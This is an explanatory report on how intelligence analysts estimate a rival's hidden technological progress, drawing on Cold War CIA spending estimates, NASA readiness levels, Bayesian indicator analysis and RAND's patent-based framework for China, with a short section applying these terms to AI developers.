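# Estimating a rival's technological progress from spending, designs and sustained effort

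## What are analysts trying to estimate, and what evidence do they have?

Estimating a rival's technological progress means judging how far another country or company has got with a technology that outsiders cannot inspect. Governments have done this in an organised way since the Second World War, mostly for weapons. They try to find out whether an enemy is building a new missile or a nuclear bomb, how well it will work, and when it will be ready. Analysts reason from what the rival spends, what it publishes and builds, and how long it keeps trying. People now reason in much the same way about artificial intelligence (AI), especially to estimate when Chinese developers will reach a given capability and how far they are behind American ones.

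Intelligence services call this work scientific and technical intelligence. Robert Clark's mid-1970s survey of the field, *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, traces it to 1939, when Britain assigned the physicist R. V. Jones to the intelligence branch of its Air Staff. Jones's first problem was a German system for bombing targets that crews couldn't see. It used two radio beams that crossed over London. A bomber flew along one beam and dropped its bombs when it reached the other. Jones predicted the beams' frequency range, and a search aircraft found signals in that range in June 1940. British jammers then bent the beams, and for months German crews scattered their bombs over the countryside.

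Definitions of scientific and technical intelligence differ in how early in a technology's development they start. CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* covers foreign basic and applied research, engineering and production techniques, new technology, and weapon systems and their capabilities. In *An Inflection Point for Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, Holmes and Greenlee (2018) contrast the US Defense Department's definition, which centres on weapon systems, with that of an American interagency committee created in 1949, which covers "scientific potential, activity, and intent". They prefer the broader definition. It also suits this report, because an analyst who starts from a weapon already in view has missed the years when a warning would have been most useful.

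Clark wants the details because an analyst who knows what a weapon can do can infer its likely use. A Soviet long-range missile that could land within a quarter of a nautical mile of its aim point was almost surely meant for American missile silos, while one accurate only to within half a mile was probably meant for cities. Countermeasures depend on the same knowledge. American planners knew the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile well, and on some raids over North Vietnam they made it almost useless. They knew very little about the SA-6, and Israel lost large numbers of aircraft to Egyptian missile defences in 1973.

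### How far along, and how long to go

Technology maturity is how far a technology has moved from a research idea to a working system that people can use. The usual scale for measuring it comes from NASA, the US space agency. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, and in the 1990s NASA adopted a nine-level version that industry and other government bodies took up. The levels below follow NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

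| Level | What the developer has | What completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported | A peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative | A written case for feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | A rough assembly that works in the laboratory | Tests that agree with predictions |
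| 5 | Components that work in realistic conditions | Tests that agree with predictions, and defined scaling requirements |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype that works in realistic conditions | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype that works in the actual operating environment | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 8 | The final product, qualified by test and demonstration | Tests that verify predictions |
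| 9 | The final product in use on real missions | Records of mission results |

*Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's engineering handbook, adds rules that make an outsider's estimate harder. A system is only as ready as its least ready part, so a missile with a flight-proven engine and a guidance unit at level 3 is a level 3 missile. Parts that work separately but have not yet been joined together rate lower as a unit. Even a proven component drops to level 5, at least at first, when engineers move it into a new design or environment. NASA's own assessors can look inside a system for its weakest part, but a foreign analyst sees only the parts that happen to be visible, which may well be the ones the rival finished first.

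A readiness level also does not show when a technology will be ready. It records what a developer has demonstrated and under what conditions, so NASA separately assesses how difficult it will be to get from one level to the next. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 manual from the audit office of the US Congress, likewise warns that a readiness assessment does not judge whether a project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. Two rivals at level 4 could be a decade apart if one lacks only a test stand and the other needs a material that no one has yet managed to make.

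For a foreign programme, analysts must also estimate whether anybody has decided to build the technology. *Identifying The Future Threat* (Herbert Rothenberg, 1968), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, gives a model sentence for estimates that keeps these questions separate. The sentence has blanks for the probability that the Soviets have decided to develop a given weapon, the weapon's characteristics, and the year of completion. It leaves out whether they would deploy the weapon, which Rothenberg treated as a separate question. With this format, a reader can see which of the three judgements turned out wrong, whereas a bare "they will have it by 1975" doesn't separate them.

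### Six sources

Clark listed six sources that analysts normally use: photographs, intercepted signals, human informants, foreign scientific literature, their own side's research results, and the basic laws of physics. Many of his colleagues called photographs and signals "hard" intelligence, and informants and literature "soft". Clark thought these labels unfortunate because, in his experience, informants and literature had supplied some of the most valuable insights into foreign technology, though they took more judgement to evaluate.

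Clark included own-side research and physical law as evidence because they help the analyst judge what is feasible. A design that American laboratories have already built is plainly feasible, and one that breaks a conservation law needs no further investigation. Neither source contains any information about the rival, however, and an analyst who has only these sources ends up describing a foreign version of the home programme or a list of what is physically possible.

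In the late 1940s, the Soviet Union was a "denied area" for American analysts, a police state that restricted movement and contact with foreigners. Clarence Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, describes an October 1949 memorandum on Soviet air-to-air missiles that extrapolated its basic data from missiles the Germans had been developing. Hard evidence came later, from spy planes, satellites and receivers that picked up telemetry, the measurements a missile under test radios back to its engineers.

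Analysts may agree because they have little data to interpret. Smith finds no dispute among the agencies in a 1959 estimate of Soviet missile and space capabilities. By October 1964, they disagreed about both the capabilities of Soviet intercontinental missiles and the number of sites. Smith attributes this mainly to the agencies having more data to interpret.

### When the evidence appears

The amount of available information also changes over the life of a project, in what Rothenberg described as a "bathtub" curve. In early research, scientists commonly publish basic findings openly. They publish less as the work's usefulness for a weapon becomes clearer, until almost nothing appears. More information becomes available during test and evaluation, when outsiders can watch and listen, but by then there is little time left to respond.

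Rothenberg estimated that a complex modern weapon generally took 10 to 15 years to go from research to use. Improvements less than five years away were fairly easy to predict by extending current capabilities, so forecasting mattered most for weapons 5 to 15 years away. The best time to predict a weapon was during early research, but this was also the hardest time, because there was plenty to read but no weapon to observe yet. He considered two methods of projection, one starting from new science and the other from Soviet aims.

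The figure of 10 to 15 years is a rule of thumb that Rothenberg drew from "experience of the recent past", without listing any supporting programmes. He also acknowledged that more than a decade of attempts to make credible long-range estimates had not consistently succeeded.

The curve fits the readiness scale fairly well. Level 1 ends with a publication, which anyone can read. The next levels end with internal documents and laboratory tests, which a secretive developer keeps to itself. From about level 7 the system has to work in its real environment, which for a missile or an aircraft means outdoors. So an outsider can often tell that a rival has begun, and later that it has nearly finished. Telling level 3 from level 6 is much harder, and this causes much of the uncertainty about dates.

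### Who is building what

Clark sorted the problems that analysts face by which side is building the weapon.

Estimating a rival's progress on a technology is easiest when both sides are developing it, because the analyst can consult engineers at home who have solved the same problems. But their advice can also mislead. American missile experts delayed an accurate assessment of the Soviet SS-6 for years by insisting that it must follow American design approaches.

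Clark saw the greatest danger when only the rival develops a technology. The analyst then has to overcome sceptics at home, often scientists who tried something similar, failed, and now discourage everyone else. In the early 1960s, parts of the American intelligence community warned that Soviet antiship cruise missiles were a real threat to the surface fleet. Few took the warning seriously until one of the missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. Clark adds that many defence officials then overreacted and dismissed the US surface navy's ships as easy targets.

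When only the analyst's own side develops a weapon, an estimate that the rival is developing it too can persist for years because it is hard to disprove. As an Air Force intelligence officer in the early 1960s, Clark read year after year that the Soviet Union was probably developing a particular kind of interceptor radar and would deploy a computerised air defence system like the American one. By 1974, as far as anyone could tell, it had done neither, but both estimates were still as hard to disprove as they had been in 1964.

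When neither side has the weapon, analysts cannot even use a home programme to judge what is practical, and they face questions that begin with "What if". One senior official suggested that the Soviets might be planning to put giant ultraviolet lasers into orbit some 25,000 miles up, to destroy American warheads in flight. It would have cost them more than the Apollo moon landings cost the United States. CIA analysts spent considerable time on the idea and concluded that no such programme existed. Clark expected the idea to come back anyway, because problems of this type "simply go through cycles".

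Clark's claim that in this field "it is almost impossible to disprove anything" explains why such estimates persist. A lack of information about a foreign project cannot show that the project does not exist, because it may be well hidden. He illustrated the problem with an invented story in which each failure to find a microphone adds to the fear of it. The Soviet embassy obtains a classified briefing, and an officer concludes that there must be a microphone in the auditorium. A search finds nothing, so the officer decides that the microphone must be well concealed. An electronic sweep also finds nothing, so the officer decides that the Soviets must have invented a microphone that no sweep can detect.

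Clark's remedy was Occam's razor, the rule of explaining observations with as few hypotheses as possible. The rule is a sensible way to choose a working assumption, and it would have stopped the search of the auditorium. But it does not show how confident an analyst should be after a long silence.

### How much one observation should count

For that an analyst needs some way of grading evidence, and the CIA tried one out in the late 1960s. An indicator is something observable whose presence changes the probability that a rival has reached a given stage. Its strength is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the case of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 to 1. The analyst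 then updates by multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An observation that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 to 1 and changes nothing, however alarming it looks.

Invented numbers can illustrate Clark's undying estimates. Suppose that a secret radar programme, if it existed, would have a 10 percent chance each year of leaving a trace that outsiders would notice. A year of silence then has a probability of 0.9 if the programme exists and 1 if it does not, a ratio of 0.9. If the odds start even, ten silent years reduce the odds that the programme exists to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is roughly three to one against. This is a substantial change, but far from disproof. The calculation also overstates the evidence because it treats the years as independent, when a rival that hid its work well last year will probably hide it well this year. If the annual chance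 of a trace were 50 percent, the same decade of silence would give odds of about a thousand to one against. Silence is therefore weak evidence at the bottom of the bathtub, where traces are unlikely, but strong evidence against a system that would have to be flying by now.

*A Theorem for Prediction*, an earlier article by Zlotnick, describes the CIA's trial, in which analysts in 1967 went back over the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They set the odds as of January 1962 at ten to one against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. They then gave each later event a likelihood ratio, discounted for the reliability of the reports. The odds against had fallen to three to one by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October. The method would not have corrected that September's mistaken official estimate, but it did show how quickly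 the odds were shifting.

The trial also exposed a weakness that matters for hidden technology in general. Many reports of one event count as a single piece of evidence, so the large volume of reporting on Cuba shrank to a few separate items. The final odds therefore depended heavily on the starting odds, which Zlotnick thought might be more intuition than evidence. Two careful analysts can agree about every indicator and still disagree about the rival if they start with different odds. Zlotnick also points out that governments reconsider their decisions, so a sign of what a rival intended in January is a poorer guide to what it intends in February.

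### The terms for AI

The same terms apply to AI developers, with a few additions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download and examine its trained parameters, which are the numbers the developer adjusts during training. An internal model is one that a developer has trained but not released to the public.

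An open-weight model is about as close as this field comes to a captured missile, since outsiders can run it and measure what it does. Outsiders have the least evidence about internal models, and a model can stay at that stage longer than a weapon can. A missile has to be flown before its makers can trust it, whereas a developer can run most of a model's tests inside its own data centres, where a satellite can photograph only the building.

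## What does a rival's spending reveal?

A secret project still has to pay its staff and equip its laboratories after its scientists stop publishing and before they have anything to test outdoors. Its spending might therefore tell an outsider something about that period. But a government that hides a technology usually hides its cost as well. The Soviet Union published one figure for its defence budget each year, and almost no Western analyst believed it, so the CIA made its own estimates. *Soviet defense spending* (Firth and Noren, 1998) traces the history of those estimates from 1950 to 1990.

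### Pricing the Soviet armed forces

The CIA's main technique was direct costing, which its analysts also called the "building block" method. CIA's *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*, a formerly secret memorandum, describes how it worked in December 1976. Analysts began by listing the physical parts of the Soviet defence effort, such as missiles, ships, bases and men. They then put a price on each item, multiplied, and added up the results with a computer program called the Strategic Cost Analysis Model. In outline:

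annual cost = sum of (number of items × cost per item) + research and development

The counts were much better for some forces than for others. Analysts estimated how fast the Soviets were building bases from a sample that covered about 95 percent of missile facilities but 5 percent or less of ground-force facilities.

To price a weapon in dollars, analysts estimated what it would cost to build the Soviet design in an American factory. If they knew the weapon well, they did an engineering study. More often they used formulas based on the costs of American weapons, and adjusted many of the results to "Sovietize" them. For some items, usually cheap ones, they took the price of the nearest American equivalent. They priced soldiers at American rates of pay, which in effect gave the Soviet army the American rank structure. This is a form of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will design,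 plan or schedule as one's own side would.

Analysts derived most rouble prices from their dollar estimates. They compared the real Soviet prices they had with those estimates to get a ratio for each industry, then used it to convert the dollar prices of that industry's other products. Their price data were best for ships, because they had a published Soviet costing model based on merchant vessels. They had a smaller sample for missiles and extrapolated from electronics, while for ammunition they used tanks and motor vehicles.

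The CIA needed a dollar figure to compare the size of the Soviet forces with the Pentagon's budget, and a rouble figure to measure what those forces cost the Soviet economy. According to a declassified NATO paper's estimates, Soviet defence took about 9 percent of national product in 1967, in an economy less than half the size of the American one. Yet at American prices the same effort would have cost about 80 percent of what the United States spent. Much of the difference between the two measures comes from pay, because Soviet conscripts cost little in roubles and a great deal at American wages.

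### Why research was the weakest part

The method relies on counting things, and a research programme provides few things to count. According to the CIA memorandum, research and development was the only part of the estimate that analysts drew from Soviet financial data, and it was "of the lowest confidence". They started with published figures for "science" and for capital spending, and with a total for science and technology that a senior Soviet official had cited in 1975. They removed the overlaps and then used their judgement to separate military work from civilian. If they put the military share at 40 percent of the total rather than 60, the estimate would fall by a third.

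Analysts usually converted weapons costs from dollars to roubles, but they converted research costs from roubles to dollars, dividing the rouble total by a ratio borrowed from industries such as missile and aircraft production. CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* estimated that Soviet military research had cost almost 10 percent more than American military research over the period. That gap is too small to mean much, because the estimate rests on a guess about the military share of research spending and a conversion ratio from other industries.

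Working down from a published total also gave no breakdown of Soviet spending. The CIA later pointed out that only the building-block method could divide it by military mission or type of resource. The research estimate was a lump sum, so analysts could not tell from it whether the money was going to aircraft engines or lasers, and could learn almost nothing about Soviet progress in any one technology.

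### The 1976 revision

In the mid-1970s, officials elsewhere in Washington thought the CIA's rouble figures were far too low. The agency's past studies had put Soviet defence spending at 6 to 8 percent of national product. A Department of Defense (1975) memorandum put it at 10 to 20 percent, and Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told Senator William Proxmire that it was 15 percent. When Proxmire asked whether the Soviet Union had shifted more of its output to the military or only the estimate had changed, Graham replied that the estimates had been wrong.

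The CIA changed its figures in May 1976. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, by the economist James Noren, gives the figures from before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 (billion roubles, 1970 prices) | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975 (billion roubles, 1970 prices) | 34 | 55–60 |
| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national product | under 8% | 11–13% |

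The agency attributed the change to "an unusually large body of new information", some of which was secret price data. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a critical press article, reports that covertly obtained costs for particular items, including ships, did not match the CIA's figures. It also notes that the CIA had doubled its estimate of the share of defence spending that went on weapons and buildings, from about 20 percent to about 40.

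On one reading of the revision, the Soviet Union had no more weapons than the CIA had thought, but its factories used far more resources to make them. The arithmetic mostly supports this. The estimate for 1975 rose by 21 to 26 billion roubles, and according to Noren the CIA attributed about 90 percent of the increase to a better understanding of prices and costs. That leaves only 2 or 3 billion roubles, 6 to 8 percent of the old total, for larger programmes. The estimated dollar cost of the Soviet forces hardly changed. The average rouble price of the same forces must therefore have been some 55 to 70 percent higher than analysts had believed.

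It is harder to tell whether higher prices meant less efficient factories. Soviet officials set prices and subsidised some goods, so a weapon's price might not match the labour and materials that went into it. Greater complexity could also raise a weapon's price, but it should have raised the dollar cost too, and the dollar cost did not rise. Inefficiency is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the change, though analysts had been overrating the factories for years and the factories had not got any worse in 1976.

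The revision also made research look smaller relative to production. CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending*, which covers 1970 to 1974, put the cost of military research at 75 percent of investment in weapons and facilities. In the December 1976 memorandum, the averages for 1967 to 1976 put it at about half of that investment. The periods differ, but doubling the price of hardware would lower the ratio even if Soviet research stayed the same.

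The revision damaged the CIA's credibility in Washington. A Pentagon official later told a panel of outside experts that distrust of the spending estimates was growing. Noren notes that this happened just as better technical collection was improving the CIA's knowledge of the forces themselves.

The agency then misjudged the trend. It continued to report that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1981 a study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to rise through the 1980s to pay for the weapons the Soviets were developing. But in 1983 the CIA announced that spending on new weapons had been flat since 1976. By 1986 it and the Defense Intelligence Agency had moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

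Analysts thus took about seven years to notice that the growth had stopped. They saw weapons in development and assumed the money to produce them would follow. Over the same period, the military's estimated share of national product rose from 12–14 percent in the early 1970s to 15–17 percent in the early 1980s, because total military spending still grew faster than a weak economy. A rising share is therefore poor evidence that a rival is buying more weapons each year.

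### What China spends

Outsiders now argue about China's military budget in much the same way. The official figure for 2025 was about $246.5 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates the true total at $336 billion at market exchange rates. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites a $341 billion estimate from the International Institute for Strategic Studies and reports that the Pentagon's 2025 range was 32 to 63 percent above the official budget. The Pentagon's range a year earlier was 40 to 90 percent above, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China’s Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*, and in 2002 the Pentagon thought the true figure might be four times the official one.

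Other estimates are much higher. In 2023 the US senator Dan Sullivan put Chinese spending at probably close to $700 billion a year. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham tried to work out how someone could reach such a high figure. They start from the official 2024 budget of 1,670 billion yuan and add items it omits, including the paramilitary police, the coast guard, military pensions and some research. They exclude nuclear weapons, space and intelligence. Their total is $333 billion at market rates, close to SIPRI's figure for the following year, and $471 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices.

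They also add the equivalent items for the United States, which brings its spending to between $1,229 billion and $1,319 billion. They argue that people who reach the highest numbers for China usually make additions only for China.

Fravel and his colleagues estimate China's military research spending outside the official budget at 250.5 billion yuan, or $34.8 billion, a figure China does not publish. They say they estimate unpublished items from a mixture of finance ministry data and benchmarks, including the long-run ratio of some items to the official budget. Their research figure is exactly 15 percent of the official budget, so it looks like a fixed ratio. If it is, China could double its hidden research in a year and the estimate would rise only as fast as the published budget. Analysts still cannot count research spending, nearly fifty years after the CIA's memorandum.

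### The purchasing-power problem

An analyst who has a figure in yuan must still convert it to dollars. The market exchange rate is easy to find but can mislead, because a haircut or a month of a soldier's time costs much less in China than in the United States. Economists therefore also calculate purchasing-power rates, which are the number of yuan that buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. These rates depend on what the money is spent on. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* gives the rates below, of which the first three are for 2017 and the last is derived from military pay in 2024.

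| Basis for conversion | Yuan per dollar | One billion yuan in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | 6.8 | $147 million |
| Whole economy | 4.2 | $238 million |
| Machinery and equipment | 9.3 | $108 million |
| Sergeants' pay | 2.7 | $370 million |

A yuan buys more than the market rate implies when China hires soldiers, and less when it buys advanced machinery. Fravel and his colleagues attribute the high cost of equipment to import barriers, imported machine tools, and the expense of learning to make things that other countries already make. Some of the highest estimates of Chinese spending convert the cost of fighter aircraft at the whole-economy rate, which also reflects the low prices of services such as haircuts.

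Comparing Chinese and American soldiers' wages, even at the correct rate, assumes that the soldiers do the same job. Fravel and his colleagues doubt this, because American sergeants do many tasks that the Chinese army gives to officers. If they are right, Chinese pay is low partly because the soldiers are less experienced, and raising the estimate of China's military spending to adjust for low pay treats that inexperience as military strength.

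Research spending is especially hard to convert into dollars because it combines cheap labour with expensive instruments. Fravel and his colleagues leave their research figure of 250.5 billion yuan at the market rate. It would be about $60 billion at the whole-economy rate, more than double the $27 billion at the equipment rate.

Fravel and his colleagues also check the $700 billion figure against what China owns. China has fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect if it spent that much. This is reasonable evidence, but fleets take decades to build, and SIPRI finds that Chinese military spending rose by 62 percent between 2016 and 2025. Much of the American fleet dates from years when China spent far less. An inefficient arms industry could also spend heavily and produce little, as the Soviet one probably did. But people who reach $700 billion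 by assuming that China buys its weapons cheaply can't easily argue that its arms industry is inefficient.

### From a head count to a budget

Often the analyst of a single technology has no budget to adjust, only a building and a rough idea of how many people work there. American analysts counted staff and floor space for Soviet laser research, for example. The usual calculation is:

budget = staff × annual wage × (total cost ÷ payroll)

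Suppose an analyst thinks that a Chinese laboratory has about 3,000 staff, but that the number could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The only wage figure available is a Chinese sergeant's pay, which Fravel and his colleagues report as 7,300 yuan a month, or 87,600 a year. The analyst treats this as the minimum for a researcher and guesses that the average is 1.5 times that. The total cost, including equipment and materials, might be three times payroll. All of these numbers except the sergeant's pay are invented.

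| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Annual wage (yuan) | 87,600 | 131,400 | 197,100 |
| Total cost ÷ payroll | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Budget (million yuan) | 350 | 1,183 | 3,991 |
| Budget at 7.2 yuan per dollar | $49 million | $164 million | $554 million |

Each input is uncertain by a factor of only 1.5 in either direction, but the errors multiply, so the high budget estimate is more than eleven times (1.5⁶) the low one. If the analyst also can't decide between the market rate and the whole-economy rate of 4.2, the estimates range from $49 million to $950 million.

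This worst case assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of 1.5 raised to the power √3, or about 2. That gives a range of roughly $81 million to $331 million at the market rate. But the errors may not be independent. For example, if half the building is a warehouse, the analyst has probably overestimated both staff and equipment.

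### What follows from a budget

The laboratory's estimated budget adds nothing to what the analyst already knew about its progress, because it is only the staff count multiplied by some assumptions. The CIA's building-block totals had the same limitation. Analysts had to know about a missile before they could price it, so the total could not reveal a missile they had missed. A spending figure is independent evidence only when it comes from a separate source, such as a budget document or a stolen price list.

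Good financial evidence shows most clearly how much priority a government gives to defence. The CIA came to believe that the Soviet Union spent 11 to 13 percent of its output on defence, a share that requires sacrifices elsewhere. The strain can be greater than the overall share implies. In the mid-1980s the CIA calculated that weapons purchases took no more than 7 percent of Soviet national product but over 25 percent of the country's machinery output. By contrast, SIPRI puts China's military spending at 1.7 percent of national product, the same as its average for 2016 to 2024. That spending has grown with the economy, without any obvious change in priority.

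Spending also limits how much a rival can do at once. Noren describes how CIA economists used costs to test a draft forecast of Soviet and Chinese air defences. They found the numbers of fighters and missiles unrealistically high, because building them would have slowed heavy industry and required a far larger electronics industry than anyone expected. The same reasoning applies to research. If a rival can spend at most $2 billion a year on a field, and each serious attempt costs at least $500 million a year, it can run no more than four at once. But analysts usually base the minimum on costs in their own country, and a rival may have found a cheaper way.

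Money is much weaker evidence about results. Spending more doesn't make an arms factory or an AI developer efficient, and the 1976 revision showed that analysts could misjudge efficiency badly even when they had counted the weapons well. A large effort also doesn't show that the plan is sound. In the 1950s the Soviet Union took less than two years to plough up an area of new farmland a quarter larger than the whole American wheat area. CIA analysts compared the soil and growing conditions with those of the Canadian prairies and concluded that harvests would average little more than half of what Soviet officials implied. The size of the programme alone would have suggested that the plan was sound.

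Estimating a completion date from spending is harder still. Analysts who know the cost of the remaining work can divide that cost by the annual budget to get a rough time to completion. This may work for the tenth ship of a class. For a new technology, analysts do not know the remaining cost, and often the people doing the work do not either, because it depends on unsolved problems.

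## What do published papers and patents reveal?

A scientific paper lists its subject, its authors and often its funder, while a budget total gives only an amount of money. Papers also appear early, before secrecy sets in at the bottom of Rothenberg's bathtub curve. However, most basic research never leads to a weapon, and a large country publishes far more of it than any group of analysts can read, so they need a way to decide which papers matter.

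### Working up from science, or down from goals

In Rothenberg's inductive method, analysts ask working scientists what advances they expect in the next few years. The analysts then work out what engineers could make from those advances: first new materials or devices, then components, then subsystems, and finally a complete weapon.

The inductive method's main weakness is the number of possibilities it produces. If an advance could lead to five devices, each device to five components, and so on through the four steps, it would lead to 5⁴, or 625, possible weapons. Rothenberg also noticed that the reasoning can be circular. Analysts take heavy activity in a field as a sign that an advance is near, but governments pay for most research, and officials may favour a field because they already want something from it. The activity then partly reflects the rival's goals, which the method is not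 supposed to rely on. However, the method can suggest weapons that nobody has thought of, which Rothenberg considered the most likely to surprise.

The deductive method starts with the rival's goals. Analysts ask what Soviet leaders will want over the next 10 to 20 years, which military missions would help them get it, which weapons those missions need, and what research each weapon needs. The answers give a template of how much effort each field of research should receive and how that should change over time. Analysts then look for the same pattern in actual Soviet research. Work in a single field can reveal a weapon if nothing else requires research in that field.

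To build the template, the analyst has to choose among alternatives as a Soviet planner would, and Rothenberg doubted that knowing Soviet history and culture would be enough to do this. The method also assumes that planners compare their options systematically. He pointed out that Americans made many major decisions in other ways, and he had no evidence that the Soviets were more methodical. The pattern is also hard to see because ordinary science adds noise and secrecy removes some papers. When two weapons need the same research, there may also be less of it than their templates together predict.

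The CIA chose the deductive method for its first trial, though Rothenberg admitted it was "not yet certain just how" analysts would overcome the difficulties. Neither method can predict a true breakthrough.

### RAND's framework for China

More than fifty years later, RAND, an American research organisation, built a mainly deductive system for the Pentagon and used software to do much of the reading. *Measuring China's Science and Technology Progress* (Shlapak, Ohlandt and Schmid, 2024) describes this system, called the Military Advances in Science & Technology (MAST) framework. It has four phases, and only one of RAND's three tests went through all of them. In that test, the researchers began by asking what China's leaders want for their country in 2045.

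In the first phase, experts identify what the Chinese military will need. One panel concluded that being able to subdue Taiwan would remain a core mission until the dispute is resolved. A second considered how China might fight over Taiwan in twenty years' time and concluded that it would want to attack the hubs that support America's networked forces. A third suggested suitable weapons. Most were predictable, such as cyberattacks, but one unexpected suggestion was a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. RAND told the panels to reason as Chinese planners would, to keep them from projecting their own thinking onto China.

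In the second phase, software searched patents and papers in English and Chinese for technical terms such as "Marx generator". The researchers used each round of results to improve the next list of terms, and so narrowed the search from electromagnetic pulses in general to high-power microwave weapons.

In the third phase, analysts measure China's progress on the chosen technology over time, with 17 measures in three categories.

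| Category | Measures |
|---|---|
| Output | International papers; Chinese-language papers; scientific quality; patent grants; links between patents in different technical classes |
| Capacity | Chinese authors; theses; institutions that publish; organisations that hold patents; reach of co-author networks within China; reach of co-author networks abroad; test facilities |
| Leadership interest | Calls for proposals from China's National Natural Science Foundation; the foundation's spending; papers with defence funding; papers from military universities; mentions in *PLA Daily* and *People's Daily* |

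The fourth phase condenses the results into a coloured dashboard that a busy official can read.

The microwave test found that Chinese researchers and organisations held 90 percent of the world's new patents in the field. Shlapak and his colleagues concluded that by 2030 China might be able to deploy microwave weapons comparable to those from an American missile project. They also identified two organisations and two individuals who were deeply involved in the research.

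The other two tests used only part of the framework. One found that China led the world in quantum communications but not in quantum computing. The other tested, in hindsight, how early open data would have revealed China's interest in hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The measures of research capacity would have signaled that interest in 2005, and the measures of output in 2007.

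### What the tests leave out

China's first known test flight of a hypersonic glide vehicle took place in January 2014, so a flag in 2007 would have given about seven years' warning, within the 5 to 15 years that mattered most to Rothenberg. But RAND chose the case knowing that China had gone on to build the weapon. The case shows that the framework can flag a real programme, but not how many other technologies it would have flagged in 2007 that came to nothing.

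A hypothetical example shows why the false-alarm rate matters. Suppose analysts screen 100 technologies, 5 of which will become weapons, and the framework flags all 5. If it also flags one in five of the other 95, it produces 24 flags, and only about a fifth of them are right. If it flags one in fifty of the others, about five in seven flags are right. The hypersonics test is equally consistent with both rates. RAND's published summary gives no false-alarm rate, and the two-volume study behind it is not public.

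The quantum test is somewhat more reassuring. Many people feared that China was ahead in quantum computing, and the framework did not confirm this, so the measures evidently don't flag every technology that worries Americans.

The 17 measures also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because at least 12 of them come from papers, theses and patents. If a military university hires fifty physicists to work on microwaves, the counts of papers, authors, defence-funded papers and military-university papers may all rise together. Those four increases would count as one piece of evidence, as with the Cuban reports that Zlotnick described.

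Most of the measures are also weak evidence of technology maturity. The one that RAND labels "technological maturity" records how patents link different technical classes, which is not evidence that anything works. An inventor can usually patent a design without building it, so a country could lead the world in papers and patents on a weapon while its engineers were still at level 3 on NASA's scale. Test facilities are better evidence of maturity, but they are only one of the 17 measures. Shlapak and his colleagues accept in a note that the framework can at best rank topics by China's apparent interest in them. If so, the 2030 date for microwave weapons must rest largely on the experts' judgement.

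The patent data also covered only 2000 to 2017. A warning system that uses data several years old loses much of the lead time that made early research attractive.

### What a patent count measures

The 90 percent figure is a share of patents, so it does not establish a similar lead in working weapons. RAND's patent scorecard for the field includes terms such as "electrostatic discharge" and "electromagnetic interference shielding", which also apply to ordinary electronics, though RAND did judge China's microwave research to be heavily military. Patents are also public, so a government that wanted to hide its best microwave weapon would be unlikely to publish the design.

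Subsidies inflated Chinese patent counts further. For years, local governments in China paid companies and universities to obtain patents, so an applicant could gain from applying to patent an invention of little value. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications and to phase out the remaining subsidies. RAND's data all predate that order.

How much subsidies distort a comparison between countries depends on the size of the lead. Suppose that subsidies tripled the number of Chinese patents in every field. Where China holds 90 patents out of 100, it would have held 30 out of 40 without subsidies, or 75 percent. But where it holds 60 out of 100, it would have held only 20 out of 60 and been well behind. Comparisons between two Chinese fields are less distorted, provided the subsidies inflated both about equally. RAND's modest claim to rank China's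 interests is therefore safer than any claim about who is ahead.

Schmid (2023), one of the framework's creators, made a similar point about national comparisons in *Rethinking who's winning the US-China tech competition*, warning that in a contest based on measures "quantity can overshadow quality". Some popular indicators are worse than patents. The Wire China's *Measuring and Mis-measuring China's Scientific Rise* (2022) criticises using high-tech companies' profits, or the number of semiconductors a country makes, as evidence of scientific strength. A factory can make many chips using science that others did decades ago.

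### When the papers stop

A sudden lack of papers can also be evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. In April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union start its own. President Roosevelt had indeed approved work on a bomb in October 1941.

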